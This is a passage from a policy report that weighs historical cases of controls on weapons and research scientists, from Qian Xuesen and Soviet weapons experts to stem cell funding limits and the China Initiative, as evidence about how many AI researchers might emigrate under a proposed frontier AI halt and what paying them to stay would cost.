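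West German politicians discussed a law against weapons work abroad but never passed one, so we don't know whether a legal ban would have brought the engineers back from Cairo. Instead the government, at Israel's urging, helped them find jobs at home. Most of them, including Pilz, left Egypt in 1964 and 1965, and the programme never recovered. This sequence suggests that the jobs did more than the letter bombs to draw them away, but it does not prove it, because two years under threat may have made the job offers more attractive. Egypt was also short of money by then, partly because of its war in Yemen.

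West Germany could make attractive offers because it was building an aerospace industry and had joined a European project to launch satellites. Engineers could return and keep designing rockets. MIRI's proposed placements, like the grants that Western governments gave to Soviet weapons scientists after 1991, would require people to change fields, so the Egyptian case is only weak evidence for such placements.

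### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen lost his work because officials stopped trusting him, whereas all these Germans lost theirs because governments had banned it. Critics of tight security cite his case most often. *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer* (Krige, 2018) describes his early career. He graduated in Shanghai in 1934, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1939. During the war he helped develop the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, and near the war's end he went to Europe with his mentor, Theodore von Kármán, to assess missile development there.

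In June 1950 the US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance, alleging that he had belonged to a Communist group in the 1930s, which he denied. Without a clearance he could no longer do much of his work, and he announced that he would go back to China. Customs officers seized his luggage, and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. The government then ruled that it should deport him as a Communist, but forbade him to leave because he knew too much. For five years he taught at Caltech, reported regularly to the immigration service and could not travel beyond Los Angeles County without permission. In 1955 American and Chinese diplomats negotiated over the citizens each side was holding, and the US let him go.

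He reached China that autumn. In 1956 the government put him in charge of a new missile research academy, and he remained a leading figure in the programme for decades. In 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it launched a satellite. He had help from the Soviet Union, which supplied missiles, drawings and advisers from 1957 until it withdrew its support in 1960, and from thousands of Chinese engineers, some of them also trained abroad. China would very probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps several years later.

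The delay helped the United States because Qian had lost access to secret work in 1950, so what he knew of American weapons was five years old when he left, after a period of rapid progress. But the delay probably set China back by less than five years. China entered the Korean War in late 1950 and had very little industry that could have made missiles. If Qian had arrived that year, he might have spent much of the time waiting for factories, although he could also have started training engineers sooner. In California, cut off from classified projects, he turned to the mathematics of automatic control and in 1954 published a textbook on it, *Engineering Cybernetics*. The subject is directly useful for guiding missiles, so apart from his ageing secrets, he may have been more valuable to China in 1955 than he would have been in 1950.

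An exit ban on AI researchers would probably achieve more with the same delay, because detailed knowledge of how to train a frontier model goes out of date in a year or two while other developers keep making progress. But if the whole field had halted, that knowledge would age much more slowly, because nobody would be developing newer methods. A researcher who left five years into an effective halt might still know as much about frontier methods as anyone in the world.

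The suspicion probably also drove Qian to leave. He had visited China in 1947 and come back, taken a senior chair at Caltech, and applied for American citizenship in 1949, all signs that he meant to stay. He decided to go within weeks of losing his clearance. His father was old, and the new government in Beijing was appealing to Chinese scientists abroad to come home, so he might have left eventually anyway. Still, Dan Kimball, the senior navy official who had tried hard to stop him from leaving, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

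If that reading is right, the two controls worked against each other. Withdrawing his clearance gave him a reason to leave, and the exit ban then kept him in the country for five years, during which he did no secret work. American suspicion of Chinese-born scientists has revived in recent years, so the same sequence could recur in AI. The risk would be greatest under rules that singled out researchers by nationality, since the people they offended would often have another country ready to take them. Rules that applied to everyone in the field would at least not cast doubt on the loyalty of particular researchers.

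### Famous leavers and forgotten stayers

These cases show that some researchers leave under controls, but not how often. Tank used a false name, the engineers in Egypt took jobs there, and Qian waited for a diplomatic bargain. Writers on AI policy know about Tank and Qian because they left and then built something, but hardly anyone writes about researchers who stayed, such as an aerodynamicist who found other work in Germany in 1946.

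Suppose two countries each impose controls on 5,000 researchers. In one, 50 leave, and in the other, 1,000 do. Each group might easily include two or three people who become famous abroad, so a reader who knew only the famous names could not tell a departure rate of 1 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

The limited evidence on those who stayed suggests that leaving was the exception. About 2,000 engineers were with Tank at Bad Eilsen in 1945. Fifteen Germans attended the meeting that chose the Argentine fighter, and more joined the project later, but by Löllmann's account only five went on to India. Roughly 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States when the Communists took power in 1949. Most of them stayed, although for some years the U.S. government barred many with technical training from leaving. Those who stayed included Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee, who won the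 Nobel Prize in Physics in 1957. Neither comparison reliably measures how many people left because of the controls, since some of Tank's 2,000 went to the United States or Britain instead, and the Chinese scholars had many reasons to stay or go that had nothing to do with American controls.

The well-known cases also overstate the average emigrant's output, because someone who moved abroad, found no equipment and gave up after three years leaves little trace. Both distortions make the critics' argument look stronger than it is. But the histories may omit researchers who left quietly for secret programmes, whose hosts had every reason to keep silent, and this would bias the record in the other direction.

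To measure a departure rate, a historian would need a list of everyone the controls covered and would have to find out where each person went. Such lists should exist for Germany, since Law No. 25 required every institute to register its research and technical staff.

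## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991 and paying experts to stay

There is a fuller record of what happened to Soviet scientists after the country collapsed in 1991, because economists have traced thousands of them through the journals they published in. Western governments also paid tens of thousands of people there to work in safer fields, a version of what MIRI proposes for AI researchers.

### Weapons experts without pay

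The Soviet state employed huge numbers of scientists, many of them on weapons. Its biological weapons programme alone employed about 70,000 people, according to a former senior official of the programme cited in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. After 1991, state funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent in three years, and many institutes paid their staff late or not at all. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in despair over these conditions. His employees had gone without wages for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to a memo published by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

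Western governments feared for years that Soviet weapons scientists would sell what they knew. In 1992 CIA director Robert Gates told Congress that he was particularly concerned about biological weapons specialists, because their skills had no civilian use. The Russian social scientist Tikhonov (2001) surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises and found conditions so poor that a significant share of the experts seemed likely to consider selling their services.

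Governments responded in two ways. Russia stopped some experts from leaving, and Western countries paid many more to do civilian research at home.

### The engineers at Sheremetyevo airport

The best-known use of exit control followed a North Korean attempt to recruit Russian missile specialists. In February 1992 Anatoliy Rubtsov began looking for recruits in Miass, a town in the Urals where the Makeyev design bureau developed missiles for submarines. He posed as a Russian official but was working for North Korea, and he offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month, according to press reports collected in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments*. A Russian security official said in The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* that the bureau was short of money and its staff were interested. Ten of them flew to North Korea in August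 to check that the offer was genuine.

On 15 October 1992 police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo-2 airport as they were about to leave for North Korea. Three weeks later they stopped a second group, which brought the total to 64. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months before the engineers went back to Miass.

Russia also put pressure on North Korea. A Russian deputy foreign minister threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear experts. But that November Russia announced that it had uncovered a large North Korean recruitment operation and expelled the general running it from the embassy in Moscow. By then Russian intelligence was reportedly watching 3,500 nuclear physicists.

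The police had an easy case because dozens of colleagues from one design bureau were travelling together, through the capital's main airport, to a country that few Russians had any reason to visit. A single engineer with a visa for an ordinary tourist destination would have been much harder to notice. Since 1996, Russian law has allowed the state to ban foreign travel for five years, and in some cases ten, by anyone who has known its most sensitive secrets.

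Stopping the engineers also did not keep their work in Russia. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* describes Makeyev designs that resemble missiles North Korea built later, although the evidence that North Korea obtained the designs is partly circumstantial. Shuster (2018) argues in *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?* that the country could not launch warheads without Russian or Ukrainian technology. Some of the help began before the borders opened. According to a secret Russian military memorandum that a Japanese magazine disclosed in 1994, 160 Russian specialists had assisted North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes since the mid-1980s.

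### The International Science and Technology Center

The main Western programme was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in Moscow in 1992. It funded and oversaw civilian research by former weapons scientists at their own institutes, and paid them grants of about $400 to $700 a month. Even senior biologists at the old weapons institutes were then supposed to earn only about $100 a month, and many did not receive it.

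The centre was meant for people with weapons expertise, not for every scientist in financial difficulty. At first it supported nuclear and missile experts almost exclusively. It began to include biologists in 1994, but slowly, because much research on dangerous germs could serve either medicine or war. By early 1999 the ISTC had spent nearly $190 million and was funding 17,800 scientists, of whom 1,055 were former biological weapons specialists. That is less than $11,000 per scientist since the centre began.

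The Scientist's *From Russia, with Labs* describes an organisation with about 170 staff that dealt with more than 700 institutes in Russia and six other former Soviet republics. Its clients included Boeing and Samsung. By 2003, it and a sister centre in Kiev had supported tens of thousands of nuclear weapons scientists and engineers. But Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (2003) reported that permanent civilian jobs had proved extremely difficult to find. After ten years, many of these people still depended on temporary grants.

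Some members of the US Congress objected to joint projects with the biologists, arguing that the money could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. The State Department replied that Russia would go on studying dangerous diseases anyway, and that American scientists were getting into laboratories that had once been top secret. Both arguments would apply to AI. A team of former frontier researchers on government pay would be easy to find and interview, but also ready to resume work if the agreement collapsed.

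Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC and completed its withdrawal in 2015, after which the centre moved to Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* links the decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists, who had been the programme's natural defenders. Russia was also much richer than in 1992 and needed the money less. The Russian security services presumably did not welcome the foreign access that Washington valued. If an AI programme paid researchers in another country, the host government could likewise end it whenever it no longer wanted foreigners to know what its experts were doing.

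### Ball and Gerber's survey

Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003 to find out whether such grants changed anyone's mind. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that a fifth of them would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture on their survey, puts the figure at 21 per cent and names the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

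Among scientists who had received a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not. Half of the sample had received a grant, so the overall share should be about 18.5 per cent, not 21. The published summary does not explain this discrepancy, but it is too small to affect the main result.

The more serious problem is that the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who won them may have been better at their work, with better prospects in Russia or the West, or already more sympathetic to the West. Either would make them less interested in going to Iran even if the grant had no effect. Ball and Gerber partly addressed this by comparing them with scientists who had received only Russian grants, and found that the Western grant holders were still less willing to go. This makes it less likely that ability alone explains the difference,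 but scientists who already liked the West may still have been more likely to apply for Western grants.

The survey also left out the scientists who worried governments most, those in the nuclear weapons laboratories, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Among those surveyed, though, scientists who had worked on weapons were no more willing to move than the others. Older scientists, women and those who lived in or near Moscow were less willing.

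Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. The controls presumably would not have applied to most of them, but their approval suggests that scientists do not necessarily resent such limits when they accept that the work is dangerous. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their own work is, so they would probably resist the same controls more.

### What $500 did for Soviet science

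The financier George Soros ran a separate programme for basic scientists, most of whom had nothing to do with weapons. In 1993 his International Science Foundation gave more than 26,000 of them $500 each, about a year's salary. The foundation wanted to pay quickly, so it used a simple rule. Scientists qualified if they had published three papers in approved journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year. They also had to promise to spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked whether they did.

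In *Saving Soviet Science*, the economist Ganguli (2011) used this rule to avoid the problem that weakens the survey. For example, if two physicists of the same age in the same city each had three papers, one whose earliest paper came out in 1988 would qualify, while one whose earliest came out in 1987 would not. Chance largely decided who qualified, so across many such pairs, any later difference between those who did and those who didn't is probably due to the grant.

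Not everyone who qualified applied, and errors in matching names put some grant holders on the wrong side of the line. Crossing the threshold therefore raised the share of scientists with a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To find the effect of the grant itself, Ganguli divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in grant holding. For papers published between 1994 and 1997:

effect of a grant = 0.4 extra papers ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers

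Her regression, which also accounts for career length, gives a lower figure of 1.9 extra papers. Scientists who just missed the threshold published about 1.7 papers in those years, so the grant more than doubled recipients' output. The foundation paid roughly $100 for each extra paper.

The grant also kept people in science. Only half of those who had just missed it were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and Ganguli estimates that a grant raised this share by about 40 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from dividing the actual difference between those just above and just below the line, about six points (55 against 50 per cent, after rounding), by a small number, which magnifies any error along with the effect. The benefit came mainly outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other ways to earn a living or fund their work. Ganguli reached the same main conclusions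 about output and staying in science in the published version of *Saving Soviet Science* (2017).

The results on emigration are much less encouraging. Across the whole sample, the $500 grant had no statistically significant effect on emigration among scientists who kept publishing. Among those in Moscow, it appeared to reduce emigration by 32 percentage points, but that number is hard to take literally because only about 10 per cent of the scientists just below the threshold emigrated at all. The grant may have reduced emigration from Moscow, where leaving was easiest, but probably by much less than the estimate.

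Soros's foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of the top scientists. Ganguli matched the leaders of these teams with similar scientists who had narrowly missed out. The team grants raised the leaders' output by about 8 per cent and their rate of emigration by nearly six percentage points. Ganguli suggests that the money kept the leaders productive long enough to find a post abroad. A programme that paid AI researchers to do excellent safety research might also keep them attractive to a foreign laboratory, since the work there would require many of the same skills.

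### Who emigrated

Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated were younger, more productive and more likely to be men than those who stayed.

Most Soviet mathematicians also stayed. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, the economists Borjas and Doran (2014) identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians from their publications and found that 1,051 of them, just under 9 per cent, emigrated after the collapse. The 336 who went to the United States had already published an average of ten more papers than those who did not go there. These figures would miss mathematicians who gave up research after moving, so the true share of emigrants may be somewhat higher.

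Still, 9 per cent is low, given that the border had just opened, pay at home had collapsed and American universities were hiring. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that 6 per cent of critical AI researchers would leave each year under controls, which would exceed the mathematicians' total within two years. AI researchers may be more mobile, because many already work in a foreign language or have colleagues in several countries, but they would also be giving up much more comfortable lives.

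Borjas and Doran also measured how the émigrés affected American mathematics. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and brought many results that Americans did not know. But American mathematicians in the same fields published about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and the total output of American mathematics did not rise. The number of university posts was more or less fixed, so the émigrés took jobs that Americans would have held. Something similar could happen in an AI laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, where each experiment a newcomer runs takes computing time from somebody else. However, a government that badly wanted the know-how would probably provide more computing time. Colleagues training one model together also have more reason to teach each other than mathematicians competing for posts do.

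A companion study, *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2014), looked at the mathematicians who stayed. The average Soviet mathematician did not publish less after a co-author emigrated, but among those with the most distinguished collaborators, output fell by 8 per cent for every 10 per cent of their co-authors who left. If AI research is similar, an official project could lose a fair number of ordinary staff with little harm, but losing its best people would also slow the work of those who stayed.

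### The exodus that did not happen

The mass departure of weapons specialists had not happened by 1999. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the largest Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that wanted biological weapons. Iran had offered some former weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, about 50 times a senior salary in Russia. Most refused, but scientists told the *New York Times* that at least five colleagues had accepted. An Iranian opposition group also said that several Russians had signed contracts with Iran's defence ministry, though the group had an obvious interest in saying so.

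Biopreparat had employed about 9,000 scientists and engineers. If a fifth of them had acted on the kind of willingness that Ball and Gerber measured, about 1,800 would have gone. The five known cases are a minimum, since anyone who went to a secret weapons programme had good reason to hide it, but the true number would have to be hundreds of times higher to match what people said they would consider.

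Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Soviet weapons experts had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Others did not want to leave their families and live in an unfamiliar culture, even for far more money. Some who were willing to work for another country got no offer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of the main biological weapons institutes, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 and reportedly never got an answer.

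The exodus might not have happened even without the ISTC. Biologists received hardly any of the centre's money until the late 1990s, and by then they had been as poor as anyone for several years, yet there is no sign that they left for hostile states in large numbers during that time. The low count of emigrants also leaves out any Russians who may have helped foreign weapons projects from home by e-mail and fax, which Issues in Science and Technology called "moonlighting by modem".

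### What it would cost to pay AI researchers

Soviet weapons experts were cheap to keep at home because they were desperate for money. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) could pay a senior biologist four to seven times their usual salary for less than $10,000 a year. Its grants were about a tenth of Iran's best offers but seem to have been enough, perhaps because scientists who could support their families at home had little reason to move.

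The top AI researchers earn millions of dollars a year, so a supplement that only kept them out of poverty would give them no reason to stay. Because their pay varies enormously, and much of it comes in company shares whose value depends on work that a halt would forbid, the table uses three assumed averages for pay. The size of the smallest group is roughly the number of people David Luan said he would trust to build a frontier model, and the size of the largest is the MIRI drafters' estimate of technical staff at the top companies.

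| Researchers paid | At $1 million a year | At $2 million a year | At $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $150 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 500 | $500 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 5,000 | $5 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |

The ISTC's entire spending up to early 1999 would support 95 researchers for one year at $2 million each. A coalition that included the United States and China could still afford most of the sums in the table. It might also pay less than researchers earn now, because a halt would close the companies that bid for them. AI researchers also have skills that many ordinary employers want, unlike the biological weapons specialists whom Gates worried about, so a large share would find good jobs without help.

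The money would be less efficient than these totals suggest, because most of it would go to people who were never going to leave. In the earlier illustrative calculation, 30 of 500 critical researchers left each year under controls. Suppose payments halved this number, roughly the proportional difference between grant holders and others in Ball and Gerber's survey. Paying all 500 researchers $2 million a year would then cost $1 billion to prevent 15 departures, or about $67 million per departure. The coalition could not concentrate its money on a few people, but a hostile or merely ambitious government could offer 20 people $50 million each for the same $1 billion.

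Pay may also be the wrong inducement. The scientists whom Soros paid could continue the work they had chosen, as could the German rocket engineers who came home from Egypt. The ISTC asked its scientists to change their work more, but they had often lost their old work already because the state had stopped funding it. A frontier AI researcher under a halt would know that the work was still possible and that someone abroad might pay for it. The researcher could also have somewhere more appealing to go than Pyongyang or Tehran, especially if a rich country with good schools stayed outside the regime.

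Soros's rule would be difficult to copy as well. His foundation counted papers that scientists had published before they heard of the grant, so hardly anyone could change their record to qualify. An AI halt would take years to negotiate, and if governments announced they would pay frontier researchers to stop, more people would have a reason to become frontier researchers first. The coalition could save money by paying only researchers with offers from abroad, but then every researcher would want to get such an offer.

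## Measured effects of restrictions on where scientists work

Ganguli could measure the effect of Soros's grants because an arbitrary cut-off divided otherwise similar scientists. Restrictions rarely create such a cut-off, so economists compare the scientists they affect with similar, unaffected scientists and check whether the two groups' careers diverged after the restrictions began. They have done this for a limit on American stem cell funding and for a wave of investigations into American scientists with ties to China. Other economists have used taxes to estimate how readily the most successful inventors move for money.

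### The limit on stem cell funding

Scientists hoped to use embryonic stem cells to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, but obtaining the cells usually required destroying a human embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. He said there were more than 60 of these, but five years later only 21 had approval. Although scientists could still legally study newer lines with private money, the federal government paid for most basic biomedical research at universities, so many laboratories lost their usual source of funds for this work.

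Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed 365 stem cell scientists in late 2005 and 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields a few months later about whether they planned to move (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). Among those who ran their own laboratories, 34 per cent of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

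California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes Levine's finding that heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as others to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. Not everyone who receives an offer moves, though, and a fashionable new field would attract offers under any policy. About two-thirds of the stem cell scientists Levine contacted did not give usable answers, and those unhappy with the policy may have been more likely to reply.

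Levine's best evidence that policy mattered comes from comparing American states, some of which had their own restrictions on embryo research. Stem cell scientists in those states rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after he adjusted for whatever made other biomedical scientists there want to leave. But they could avoid state restrictions without leaving the country. About a third of the job offers stem cell scientists reported were in California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the field in November 2004.

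When Levine asked laboratory heads what would most influence a possible move, 37 per cent chose the network of collaborators at the new institution and 15 per cent chose state funding for stem cell research. A new AI laboratory in a country with few other AI researchers would be at a disadvantage in this respect, however well it paid.

*Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences of stem cell researchers* (Verginer and Riccaboni, 2021) followed American life scientists from 1998 to 2008 through the addresses on their papers. It compared how often scientists in different fields went abroad when they changed city. Among movers who worked on human embryonic stem cells, the share going abroad jumped in 2003, then fell back, and after 2005 was lower than among movers in other life sciences. The numbers were too small for Verginer and Riccaboni to conclude that the funding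 limit had increased emigration. California's money had a clearer effect, as the share of these stem cell movers who chose California rose from 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006.

The study's method could miss some of the people the policy affected most. It identified stem cell scientists by their publications, so a young researcher who dropped the subject in 2001 before publishing on it would appear in another group. An emigrant who joined a company and stopped publishing would not appear as a mover.

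Newspaper coverage had made the exodus seem much larger. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, left San Francisco for Britain in 2001. He decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and he gave political uncertainty as a main reason. In 2006 two prominent cancer researchers, Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, turned down Stanford for Singapore, where they expected fewer restrictions on stem cell research, according to the news agency AP. California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers* adds that lawsuits had blocked the Californian money that Stanford might have offered them. Two San Diego scientists who took posts in Singapore at about the same time kept part-time jobs at home. Copeland returned to the United States in 2011 to run a cancer programme in Texas, according to his Houston Methodist biography. These departures were too few to change the national figures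 much.

### What happened to the research

The limit on funding affected American research much more than emigration. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted how many later papers by American and by foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both subjects in the late 1990s, but no special policy applied to RNA interference. The study therefore used the American share of papers citing the RNA interference work to estimate what would have happened to stem cell research without the limit.

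By this comparison, American stem cell research was 35 to 40 per cent below its expected level after 2001. The shortfall was nearly 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 but averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference from the rest of the world. The recovery came mainly from the richest universities, which replaced federal money with donations. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Less prestigious institutions recovered only partly.

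American scientists also worked with foreign colleagues who faced fewer restrictions. The number of papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists fell in 2001, but after that the policy had no measurable effect on it. A scientist in Boston could keep contributing to the field through a partner in Israel or Britain without moving abroad.

The timing of the decline does not quite fit this explanation. American output was already 51 per cent below expectations in 2001, although Bush announced his policy only in August and a paper takes at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists may have held back after his election because they expected a restriction. The comparison also relies on only 16 stem cell papers, and unusually fast growth in foreign stem cell research would appear in it as an American decline.

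The MIRI draft's ban on assistance would rule out private donations and foreign partnerships. If it worked, researchers who insisted on continuing would have more reason to emigrate than the stem cell scientists had. The low emigration after 2001 is therefore poor evidence that few people would leave under a full ban. It is better evidence about milder measures, such as a limit on public computing grants, which would let researchers continue legally at home.

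### The China Initiative and the scientists who left

In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or appointments. The government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen with crimes. It arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped all the charges against him a year later. The Department retired the programme's name in early 2022.

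These investigations resemble the proposed interviews and employment checks for AI researchers more closely than the stem cell policy does, because they made scientists fear officials without forbidding any research. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Younger faculty and people with federal grants were more likely to have considered leaving. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

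The survey probably exaggerates the effect. An advocacy group formed in response to Chen's arrest distributed it through Chinese-American professional associations, and scientists frightened by the investigations were more likely to answer. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both biases. Many respondents had other reasons to feel unwelcome, since 83 per cent had been insulted outside work in the previous year, during the pandemic. Some who had "thought about" leaving may also never have looked for another job.

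To count scientists leaving the United States for China, Xie and colleagues searched a publication database for authors with Chinese surnames whose first paper came from an American institution and who later published only from China. They counted 370 such moves in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, and they describe the total as very small compared with the number who stayed.

These figures do not clearly show that the China Initiative increased departures. Moves to China grew by about 14 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018 and by about 12 per cent a year from 2018 to 2021. If the earlier rate had continued, about 1,580 scientists would have moved in 2021, slightly more than the actual number. A straight line drawn from 2015 through 2018 gives a forecast of about 1,410, around 80 fewer than the actual number.

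The published version of the study, by contrast, counts departures to all countries and finds 900 in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a rise of 75 per cent after the Initiative began, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a centre that studies China's economy. If that rise covers the three years to 2021, annual growth went from under 7 per cent to about 20 per cent. The evidence for a sudden acceleration therefore depends heavily on which moves one counts.

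Neither count includes a comparison group, such as Chinese scientists in Canada or Indian scientists in the United States. Chinese universities offered better pay and larger laboratories throughout this period, and pandemic travel restrictions probably delayed some moves. The last years of the data are the least reliable, because a scientist who seemed to have left in 2021 might have published from an American university again in 2022.

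### The scientists who stayed

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), which used a proper comparison group, found that the investigations did more damage to the work of people who stayed. It examined a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In August 2018 the NIH asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China.

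Jia and colleagues took 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 who had collaborated only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2 per cent fewer papers in the biomedical literature than expected from the comparison group's output, and those papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations in total. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic.

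The 2 per cent loss is roughly equivalent to 740 of the 35,140 scientists stopping work altogether. If citations measure the value of research, the loss is closer to the work of 3,500 people. The second figure may be too high, because some of the drop in citations could have come from other scientists choosing not to cite colleagues under suspicion.

These scientists were also somewhat more likely than the comparison group to move abroad after 2018. Jia and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and so few moved that emigration had almost no effect on the productivity results.

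Interviews with 12 scientists help explain how others responded. Several had stopped starting projects with Chinese colleagues and moved to different topics, which somewhat reduced their output. Some had lost access to equipment in China or to good graduate students. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had to close most of a laboratory. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each response was, but the publication data fit the scientists' accounts. Work with partners in other countries did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations.

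The NIH did not want to reduce useful medical research, so the drop in output was a loss with no benefit to the United States, whereas the purpose of a halt on frontier AI would be to make researchers change topic. If AI researchers reacted as the life scientists did, far more of them would abandon the restricted work than take it abroad. The comparison is less encouraging for permitted research, because interviews and audits could make those researchers too cautious as well.

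### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Pressure on Chinese scientists in the United States increased again after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and the government also cut research budgets. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, reporting for CNN, counted at least 85 scientists who had left American posts for full-time jobs in China since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites a *Washington Post* figure of about 850 departures since 2011. Xie and colleagues counted more than 850 in 2021 alone, so the press tallies must cover only a small, prominent fraction of those who leave.

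Recent figures suggest that budget cuts can also push researchers abroad. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, cites a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers in which 13 per cent said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of changes in funding. The head of a laboratory of 20 would answer yes after a single departure, so the share of individuals who left could be much smaller. In the same survey, 14 per cent said immigration policies had forced scientists or students to turn down offers.

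People who never settle in the United States may matter more than those who leave. The think tank ICAS reports a survey in which Chinese students of science and technology at American universities were roughly split between staying and going home. A decade earlier, about 87 per cent of new Chinese PhDs had planned to stay. The groups are not identical, since students early in a degree may be less settled than new PhDs, but the difference is large.

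Scientists who return to China also seem to improve the work of people around them. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper on elite Chinese scientists. Three years after local scientists began working with a returnee, the quality of their research, as measured by citations, was about 15 per cent higher. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that emigrants would make their new team 25 per cent more productive, which looks somewhat high compared with this result. Returnees may also choose colleagues and institutions that are already improving, which would make their influence look larger than it is.

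### How far top inventors move for money

Tax rises are useful for studying how much worse conditions have to become before people leave, because they reduce the reward for staying by a known amount. Surveys of frightened scientists cannot measure this. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used American and European patent records since 1977 to study "superstar" inventors, the top 1 per cent by the number and importance of their patents.

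Countries that raise taxes may be changing in other ways that also make people leave. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared inventors of different quality within the same country. A higher top tax rate costs a superstar inventor a lot but hardly affects one with an ordinary salary, while a recession or a change of government affects both. They also had to estimate what each inventor would have earned in every other country, which nobody can observe.

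They express the result as a mobility elasticity, the percentage change in the number of people in a country when the reward for being there changes by 1 per cent. For superstars in their home country it was about 0.03, and for foreign superstars it was about 1. Suppose a government raises its top tax rate from 40 to 46 per cent. An inventor now keeps 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a fall of 10 per cent. The number of inventors then changes by:

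home superstars: 0.03 × −10% = −0.3%

foreign superstars: 1 × −10% = −10%

A country with 1,000 domestic and 1,000 foreign superstars would lose about three of the domestic ones and 100 of the foreigners. The numbers depend on the statistical method. In an earlier draft, Akcigit and his co-authors estimated elasticities of 0.04 to 0.06 for nationals and 1.3 for foreigners, which would mean a loss of four to six nationals and 130 foreigners. In both versions, foreigners respond at least 20 times as strongly as nationals.

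Part of this contrast comes from what the elasticity measures. The number of foreign superstars in a country falls both when residents leave and when newcomers choose another country, so a loss of 100 foreigners does not mean that a tenth of those already settled there would leave. For AI, though, the loss of potential newcomers also matters.

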